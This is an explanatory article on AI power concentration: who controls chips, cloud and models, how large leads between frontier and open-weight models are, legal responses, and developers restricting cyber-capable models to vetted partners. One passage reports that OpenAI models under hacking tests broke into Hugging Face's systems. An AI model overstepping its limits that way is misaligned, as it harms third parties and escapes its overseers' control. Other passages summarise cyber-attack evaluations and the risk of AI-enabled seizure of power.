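# Whether those who control advanced AI could use their lead against others, and how law can limit it

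## What an edge in AI is, who holds one, and what using it against others means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people ordinarily need learning or judgement, such as writing a program, reading a medical scan or planning a journey. The most versatile AI systems, called general-purpose models, learn from very large amounts of text, images and other data and can then do many kinds of work. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given date. A few companies, most of them American, build the frontier models, and they depend on a few suppliers. This has led to worry that whoever controls the best systems might use them against competitors, customers, the public or other countries. People who share the worry usually propose either spreading the technology quickly, so that nobody stays far ahead for long, or accepting that somebody will be ahead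 and setting legal limits on what they may do.

Which models count as frontier depends on the date. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released a total of twelve proprietary models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). The newest top models in November included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and, from China, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements.

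### The layers of the AI industry

A frontier model depends on specialised chips, the cloud computing services that rent them out, and data. People use the model through products built on it.

Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips. It accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, against 25.4% for Google, according to Epoch AI estimates that the Hindustan Times reported in *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. The Straits Times, in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cited industry estimates that put Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre chips at around 80%. The two figures measure different things, and part of the gap may come from chips that Google builds for its own data centres, which hardly count as market sales. CUDA, Nvidia's library of ready-made AI software, also makes it harder for customers to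 switch. A firm that has written its code on CUDA must rework it before moving to a rival's chips, even if they are cheaper.

Nvidia manufactures none of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, along with chips for Nvidia's rivals. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print very fine circuits onto silicon, and Outlook India's *The AI Race* explains that only the Dutch firm ASML builds them. Governments have the most control over this layer because they decide what may cross a border. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines from Chinese buyers, and on 7 October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese AI developers rely increasingly on domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon.

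Few developers own all the chips they use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, though Epoch AI's data miss some owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also dominate the rental business, with 26%, 19% and 16% of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Oracle and China's Alibaba came next with 4% each, according to ChannelNews's *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). Those shares cover every kind of cloud service, and AI services make up only about a third of the total.

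Data is harder to measure. Much of what a model learns from is public text, but a company with a popular service also collects records of what its users do, which it can use to improve its next product. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Marciniak, a physicist who reviewed the industry's effects on rights in the European Union, names Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta as firms that combine data collection with several other layers. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal data from apps, platforms and records, also hold part of this layer but do not build models.

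In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) called the frontier in models a two-horse race between OpenAI and Anthropic, and put their yearly revenue at about $70 billion and $81 billion respectively. Google, by contrast, has a large stake in every layer. It designs chips, owns data centres, trains models, and reaches the public directly through its Gemini app. *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (IT Masters Mag, 2026) reports that the app has a billion users. Customers therefore have less choice than the range of products suggests. Someone who prefers Anthropic's Claude to Gemini may still be paying Google indirectly, since Anthropic leases Google's chips. Marciniak argues more generally that many competing models can depend on a few suppliers, so counting models alone understates how concentrated control is.

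### Lead, power, use and wrong

Talk of somebody "abusing" an "AI advantage" conflates four things. A lead, or technological edge, is how far one holder of AI is ahead of the next in capability, usually measured in months. Power is a relation between particular parties: one has power over another if it can make the other's situation worse, or get them to do something, and they have no easy way out. Using that power is an act, and a party may hold power for years without using it. A wrong is a use of power that violates somebody's rights or breaks a duty owed to them, whether or not the law already recognises that duty. A lead does not guarantee any of the other three, and a party can commit serious wrongs without one.

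Suppose a company releases a model that writes better software than any other, and half of a rival's customers switch to it. The company has profited from its lead, and the rival is worse off, perhaps ruined. But the customers switched because they got something better, and they can leave when another company overtakes it. Nobody has a right to keep customers who prefer another product, so the company has harmed the rival without wronging it. That could change if the company used its position in another way, for instance by cutting the rival off from a cloud service that the company owned and the rival ran on. The company would then be using power over the rival, and having the better model would not justify that.

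Suppose a platform that sells plane tickets works out from a woman's searches, her messages and the time of night that her father is dying and that she will pay almost anything to fly home. It charges her twice what it charges the next person. The platform may have no lead over anyone, since an ordinary model that many firms can run would be enough. Its power comes from what it knows about her and from her having no time to shop around. It has used that power, but people disagree about whether it has wronged her. Sellers have long charged different customers different prices, and few people resent discounts for students or pensioners, which are also personal prices. A defender can add that charging some people more may let the seller charge others less. But she cannot see that the price is hers alone, she never offered her distress for use in setting it, and it follows her need rather than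 the cost of the seat. The objection looks strongest when all three hold, and weakens if she can see the ordinary price and refuse hers.

The last case involves a government agency that wants to know where a man has been for the past year. To demand the records from his phone company, it would need a judge's warrant, as the US Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) for a week or more of phone-location records. So the agency buys similar records from a data broker, which got them from an app on his phone. It needs no technological lead to do this, since any buyer could have had the same file. It had power over the man long before AI, because it can investigate and arrest him. AI changes the scale, since software can easily search the movements of millions of people for a pattern. The warrant rule exists to put a judge between the state and a record of someone's life, and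 buying the record gives the state the same information without the judge. The agency can argue that it took nothing by force and that the man agreed to the app's terms. The case for requiring a warrant still seems stronger if the rule is meant to limit what the state may learn, and not merely how it learns it. Not all courts and legislators have accepted that argument.

Marciniak proposes a test for when private power threatens rights. He holds that concentration is not itself a violation, and that the risk is greatest when four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, they cannot easily replace the provider, they cannot see how the provider makes decisions, and no one can effectively review those decisions. He bases the test on a narrative review of other people's work, and no court applies it. Still, it separates the cases fairly well. The better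 coding model does not meet the second condition as long as customers can move to another provider. The ticket platform meets most of the conditions on the night in question. The test fits the agency less neatly because he wrote it for companies. But a citizen cannot switch to another government, and the purchase removes the review Marciniak asks for.

An edge in AI can belong to a company or to the few people who run it, whose interests may differ from those of its shareholders and staff. A government can hold an edge over its own citizens, whether it builds the system or buys access to it, and one state can hold an edge over others. An edge can be used against rival firms, customers, citizens or other states, and the same party can be on both sides. Anthropic, for example, competes with Google at the frontier and depends on it for chips, though Google's hold is limited because Anthropic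 also uses other suppliers' hardware. American export controls are a case of one state using its position against another, in this case China. The United States says it wants to keep advanced chips out of weapons. Whether the controls wrong China is a question for trade law and international politics, and is mostly outside the competition and privacy laws that protect customers and citizens.

### Two kinds of legal rule

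Legislators can deal with such conduct by punishing it after somebody has shown harm, or by imposing duties in advance. Most competition law takes the first approach. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and China's Anti-Monopoly Law all allow firms to be large. An authority or court examines whether a firm had enough market power and whether its conduct harmed competition or was likely to. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties in advance. The European Commission designates certain large platforms as gatekeepers, which must then meet a fixed list of duties whether or not anyone has been harmed. The EU's AI Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

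Both kinds of rule end in penalties, but in practice they differ in what the authority has to prove. Traffic law has both kinds. The police have to prove only the car's speed to fine a speeding driver, while a person injured in a crash must prove that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury to win damages.

Punishing after the fact leaves harmless conduct alone and lets the judge look at what really happened. But it is slow, and it depends on a victim or an authority finding out. The woman who paid double for her flight will probably never learn that others paid less, and the man whose movements the agency bought will probably never learn of the purchase. Duties imposed in advance work better against hidden conduct, because a platform that must disclose its pricing, or an agency that must go to a judge, has to act before the harm. However, lawmakers then have to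 guess which conduct will matter, so they will forbid some things that would have hurt nobody and write rules for products that may be quite different by the time the law takes effect. Punishment afterwards would also fail if a small group used AI to seize control of a state, because the group would control the courts too.

### How experts rate the danger

That last possibility is only part of what specialists have in mind when they rate the danger of centralized power. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each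 risk they said they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

Power centralization ranked fourth of the 24 risks, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks at 3.49. On current practice, the experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with a confidence interval from about 12% to 25%. With pragmatic efforts, the figure fell to 11%, a smaller fall than for reckless competition between developers, which dropped from about 17% to 7%. One panelist's explanation was that pragmatic measures aim at safety rather than competition, and that "Antitrust moves slowly". When experts of every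 specialism picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% covers more than the chance of an AI dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as a concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality, which puts a lead, the power it brings and its bad effects into one category. The catastrophic level included "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", but also more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. One expert who rated the risk was thinking of large firms driving start-ups out of the market. Another imagined the biggest AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance, which is similar to the case of the bought location records.

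The number also rests on fewer people than it appears to, since only 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in this risk. They study AI risk for a living and have no record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to put higher odds on extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do. Power centralization was also among the risks the panel disagreed on most, and there is no historical frequency to check the answers against. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentage, because a panel that generally overestimates risks can still rank them sensibly.

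The panel agreed more closely on who stands to lose, rating users of AI as extremely vulnerable to power centralization. For nearly all the risks, the panel placed the main responsibility on the developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. For power centralization, that means asking some of those most likely to hold an edge to restrain themselves or one another. One expert called it perhaps the most stubborn risk, because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

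## How large the lead is and whether it can last

The ticket platform and the agency with purchased phone records needed no technological lead, but other harms depend on one. A small group could plausibly use AI to take over a state only if it were well ahead of everyone who might resist and stayed ahead long enough to act. How likely that is depends partly on how large the current lead is and how fast rivals are closing it.

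### From months to a ratio

A developer has a lead of L months over a rival if it reached the rival's present level of capability L months ago. That does not show how much better the leader's system is, because four months mean more in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D).

If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead is a factor of 2 and a twelve-month lead is a factor of 8. This calculation requires a measure of capability that can double. One candidate is the length of the tasks a model can finish, which the research group METR measures by how long the tasks take skilled people. By that measure, a factor of 2 means the leader's system can handle tasks twice as long, but it doesn't mean the leader has twice the profit or twice the power over anybody.

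Now suppose the leader starts doubling every two months, while the follower still doubles every four. Over a year the leader doubles six times, a factor of 64, and the follower three times, a factor of 8, so the gap grows eightfold. If the leader began four months ahead, a factor of 2, it ends the year ahead by a factor of 16. It passed the follower's year-end level eight months earlier, but the follower, at its old pace, will need sixteen months to reach the leader's year-end level. Nearly all published estimates measure a lead by counting back to when the leader passed the follower's present level, so they understate how long catching up will take when the leader speeds up.

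### How far behind open-weight models are

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open-weight models show what AI a company or government could have without the leaders' permission.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and counted the open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher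 in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous to open models, since one that is probably worse can still pass. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's.

Six months looks like the better estimate of the lead. The gap on the index averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes a little over six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months on its generous test for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly.

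In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) found that the average lag of open-source models was almost flat, at just under five months, across 18 separate benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He had first extended a trend line through the scores the firm gives to models, and the line reached a lag of zero on the date in the title, but he did not believe that projection.

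*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different Artificial Analysis index, which keeps a common scale over time, and puts the lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. An estimate made just after a big open release will therefore show a smaller lag than one made just before. Since 2024, several major open-weight models have been roughly two to six months behind at launch. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, so the lag is nearly twice as long for a buyer who is unwilling or not allowed to use a Chinese model.

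A short lag in time can also be a large gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, was about six months behind. He added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". Under the formula, if everybody's doubling time falls from four months to two, the same four-month lag grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4.

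### The gap in hacking skills

The lag also varies with the kind of work. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), which prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Results differed in tests of hacking ability, which matter more for a lead that somebody might use against others.

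*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that same month, was the first public estimate of the lag in cyber skills from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

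AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot follow a long plan. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. AISI warned that the narrower gap could not be used to predict whether open models would match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps it had recorded.

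Kimi K3 did not match the jump. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together a week after its release. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. They also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 turned none of them into attacks that let an intruder run any program on the victim's computer, while the strongest models did so with about 20. These results are preliminary and cover few benchmarks. K3 was still far from harmless, since it did clearly better than GLM-5.2 and completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

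By October 2026 the best open-weight model on hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The gap may have reopened after the jumps in April, but it is hard to be sure because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests and no one has published the same measurement for both dates.

### How long anyone stays in first place

The top companies' leads over one another are much shorter than closed models' lead over open ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. First place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

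These figures count models, though, and a company can replace its own top model with a newer one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher in April 2026 than its GPT-5.4 Pro from March, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released a week before GPT-5.5 Pro, scored lower than both. So a company may hold first place for longer than seven weeks through successive releases. Many of the changes in first place were also small. The scores of OpenAI's two models differed by less than 2 points, while Epoch AI's confidence interval for each is at least 10 points wide, so a change of that size may be noise.

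The size of the lead that matters depends on whom the leader is dealing with. The leading company is a few weeks or months ahead of rival laboratories and of the other closed models its customers could choose, which gives it little advantage to abuse. People whom all the leading companies refuse to serve, or whom a government bars from buying, have to use open-weight models, which are three to seven months behind.

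### What public tests miss

Every figure so far comes from models that outsiders could test. Developers use their own models before releasing them, and never release some of them. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because leading companies hold back models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

The true lead is the lead measured from public releases, plus the time the leader waits before release, minus the time the follower waits. If the public lag is four months, and the leader uses its models for three months before release while the follower publishes at once, the true lead is seven months. With a four-month doubling time, that is a factor of about 3.4, compared with 2 for the public lag. If both wait three months, the true lead equals the public lag. Outsiders rarely know how long either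 side waits. Open-weight developers have less reason to wait, since they have fewer paying customers to protect and gain attention by publishing.

Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much of a lead can be missed by comparing only public models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners were already using it to find and fix software flaws before the public could use it. According to a summary of another Epoch AI analysis on jc-aiwiki, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into an attack.

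Public benchmarks can also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. A developer can tune its model to tests that it knows, and Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. The American *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that the model scored 75% on a well-known public set of programming problems, against 81% for GPT-5.5, but 42% against 78% on a private test that involved rewriting programs in another programming language. The private test may be harder, which would leave more room for differences to show. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have leaked into its training, although Z.ai had placed it above Opus 4.7 in coding.

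Old tests also hide gaps when every model scores near the maximum, as happened on the school mathematics contests in the same assessment, where all the models scored 95% or more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that measuring all models on one fixed set is a mistake.

Most of the known errors make the lead look smaller than it is, but some make it look larger. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. An attacker who has the weights can spend months doing that.

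### Whether a lead can feed on itself

All this assumes the leader and the follower improve at similar speeds. Some researchers expect AI to take over much of the work of AI research, in which case the company with the best system could use it to build a better one sooner than anyone else.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a century of technological progress in less than ten years is likely. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. Computation in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 a year, and improvements made after the main training may add another factor of 3. Together these improve the best models as much as increasing computation more than 30-fold a year would. Once AI can substitute for human researchers,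 total research effort would grow at a rate closer to that of AI than to that of humans.

A developer that uses its own AI models in research can pull ahead of its rivals only if they cannot use the same models. Once it sells a model, other laboratories can use that model in their research too, unless the developer refuses to sell to them. The advantage therefore comes mainly from models not yet on sale and from having enough chips to run many copies.

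Whether progress then speeds up depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling its capability doubles the research done each month, and each doubling needs k times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before. Nobody knows the value of k for AI research. If k is 1.8 and the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and infinitely many would fit into 40 months. If k is 2.2, each doubling takes a tenth longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

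In this model, the ratio between two developers can grow even if the follower falls no further behind in time. Suppose again that k = 1.8, and that a rival follows the same path four months behind. After two years the leader has made about 8.7 doublings and the rival about 6.6, so the leader's advantage has grown from a factor of 2 to a factor of more than 4.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks infinite growth is harder to achieve than models inspired by economics suggest. He points to the generation time, which is the time it takes to build a model, use it for research and put the results into the next one. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes at least two months, there can be at most six a year, however capable the model. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. That would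 be enough to widen a lead, so his argument weakens the most extreme forecasts more than it weakens the worry about one company pulling ahead.

A more immediate limit applies as long as people still do part of the work. Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. If AI did a quarter of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a four-month doubling would take three months. To cut it to two, as in the example of the accelerating leader, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The remaining work includes waiting for chips to run experiments and having people judge which results to trust. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such bottlenecks structural and doubts that laboratories can get round most of them by using their models in-house. Laboratories also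 have strong reasons to sell those models, which lets rivals use them.

The debate is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term people use to mean different things. Two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which works through simple models of AI speeding up AI research, said in a post for METR (2026) that different definitions have caused a lot of confusion. A company whose engineers write code faster with AI already has feedback in the weak sense, but whether each doubling comes sooner than the last is a separate question.

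The data don't settle whether leading developers' private AI tools are helping them extend their lead. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. But Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of training by trial and reward. Those are ordinary advances that human researchers could have made. If the leaders' private tools already gave them a large advantage, open-weight models should have fallen much further behind, yet on Epoch AI's generous test their lag grew only from three months to four. This is weak evidence against such an advantage, because the test would not capture a lead in unreleased models.

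### What wears a lead down and what keeps it up

Much of what a leading AI developer knows reaches its rivals. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within five years it was OpenAI's closest rival.

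Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to repeat what somebody else has done. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 a year, a follower with a third of the leader's computing power can match today's best model in about a year without inventing anything itself. Some followers have moved faster. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and came within 2 index points of it less than six months later, though the estimate of GPT-5's computation is speculative.

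Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 by illegally distilling two American models, and that Z.ai did not respond. The claim has not been proved. Distillation helps a follower get close to the leader but does little to help it overtake, because the answers come from an existing model. It also does not work on a model that the developer keeps to itself.

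Many developers now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports. Both measures help protect a lead because they let a company keep selling a model while revealing less about how it works.

Computing power may protect a lead better than secrecy, because a rival that learns a method from a paper still needs the data centres to use it. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip should perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin is rated at 50 quadrillion for running models. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but a Chinese developer would need many more Huawei chips than Nvidia chips to do the same work. Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in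 Asia until the US government tightened the rules on such rentals.

Revenue pays for the chips. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and even several more years of doubling would leave it far below the tens of billions that OpenAI and Anthropic now take in. Cheap open-weight models could still reduce the leaders' revenue. A run of AISI's simulated network attack cost roughly $85 on the closed Claude models and an estimated $46 on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues report a growing fear that models this cheap and nearly as good will turn the business into a commodity. If that happens, even the company with the best model could lose the profits it needs to stay ahead.

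In November 2026 Tom's Hardware forecast that the chip rules and the defences against distillation could widen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to as much as nine. A few weeks later, Raschka still put the lag at about three months. But Moonshot had probably trained Kimi K3.1 Pro before the tighter rules could have much effect, so the models Chinese developers release in 2027 will be a better test.

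## Models kept back for selected users

A developer's advantage comes mainly from models that its rivals cannot use, so it can protect its lead by controlling who gets them. Exclusive access means that a developer reserves a capability for itself or for users that it or a government selects. Developers keep some models in-house and share others only with chosen partners, sometimes giving the public a version of the same model with certain abilities blocked.

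One line of models can go through all of this within months. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview in-house to look for security flaws, opened it to selected partners in spring 2026 and said it did not plan to sell it to the public. Its successors come in pairs, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, for approved users, and Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the two are the same underlying model, but safeguards block or limit Fable in risky areas such as hacking and biology. The difference is small for most other work. On a test of scientific research tasks, for example, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%.

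Outsiders can do least about models that companies keep in-house, because they can't request access to a model they don't know exists. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that one of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named and has since deactivated.

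### Who got the restricted models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced eleven partners for Mythos Preview: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name them. Anthropic picked the partners itself, and was the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Partners had to use the model for defence and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote.

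Access widened in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in industries the original group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the test for joining is whether a successful attack on the organisation's software could be catastrophic. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class.

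Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organisations, and covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Specialized Access allows the same kind of testing on critical systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Approved users now pay $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the April prices. Anthropic thus went from a handpicked group to open applications in six months, though it thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools.

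On 1 September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It planned to release the model generally but to give only a small group of testers its strongest hacking abilities at first. According to Forlini, the testers included the US government and companies responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, and OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The next step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), is wider defensive use through Daybreak Blue, one level of its access programme for security work. This depends on OpenAI's own confidence in the safeguards, and it gave no date.

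Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to selected members of its Fairwind Program, which it had launched four weeks earlier with another model. The program has more than 650 member organisations and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Google checks applicants' backgrounds, limits use to their internal security teams and forbids them to share or resell access, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Organisations apply through the team that manages their Google Cloud account, so a company that buys its computing elsewhere must first become a Google Cloud customer. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan were to get Argon next, according to ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon*, but Google set no date for a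 broad release when it announced the model.

### The US government as adviser, user and censor

The US government was involved in all three releases. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with officials before announcing it and worked with them on the June expansion. Then, on 12 June, the government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

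About two weeks later the government restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to stronger safeguards and closer cooperation, MeriTalk reports. For nearly three weeks, partners abroad had been shut out even if they had passed Anthropic's checks. American customers whom the order did not cover also lost access to the models, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes their frustration.

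The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and it was one of the privileged testers of Astra. Google joined a voluntary government process for access to powerful models before release, and Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the government. An agency may therefore help decide who gets a tool that the government also uses. That is a reason to publish its criteria, even if its security concerns are sound.

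### Power over those inside and those outside

A company that gets a restricted model may gain a commercial advantage as well as safer software. OpenAI tells security firms that joining its partner programme lets them "create differentiated offerings", meaning products that set them apart from competitors. A firm outside the programme has to compete with those products without the model that makes them possible. The competitors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were both in Anthropic's first group, so neither gained an advantage over the other, but any security company that Anthropic left out fell behind both.

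Companies that get access depend on the developer too. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. By default, it keeps records of how customers use Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring. Security firms need separate approval for each product they want to build the model into, and Anthropic does not yet accept products whose customers can direct the model themselves. Anthropic also sells its own scanning product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. Safety may explain all of these rules, but they still let Anthropic decide which Mythos-based products its competitors may sell, and competition law has rules for dominant firms that cut competitors off.

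The power to withhold a model has limits. Fable 5.2 nearly matches Mythos 5.2 outside the blocked areas, so a law firm or a car maker without special access loses little. A company that Anthropic turns down can also try OpenAI or Google, but all three have favoured governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and a small company that fails one developer's test may well fail the others'.

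The developers reply that a tool that finds flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so those who will repair the flaws should get it first. Flynn calls the time this gives them an "adaptation window". There is evidence that defenders use this time. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mythos Preview had earlier found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found one in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the fault. When the maintainers of such programs fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, even those who never had access to the model.

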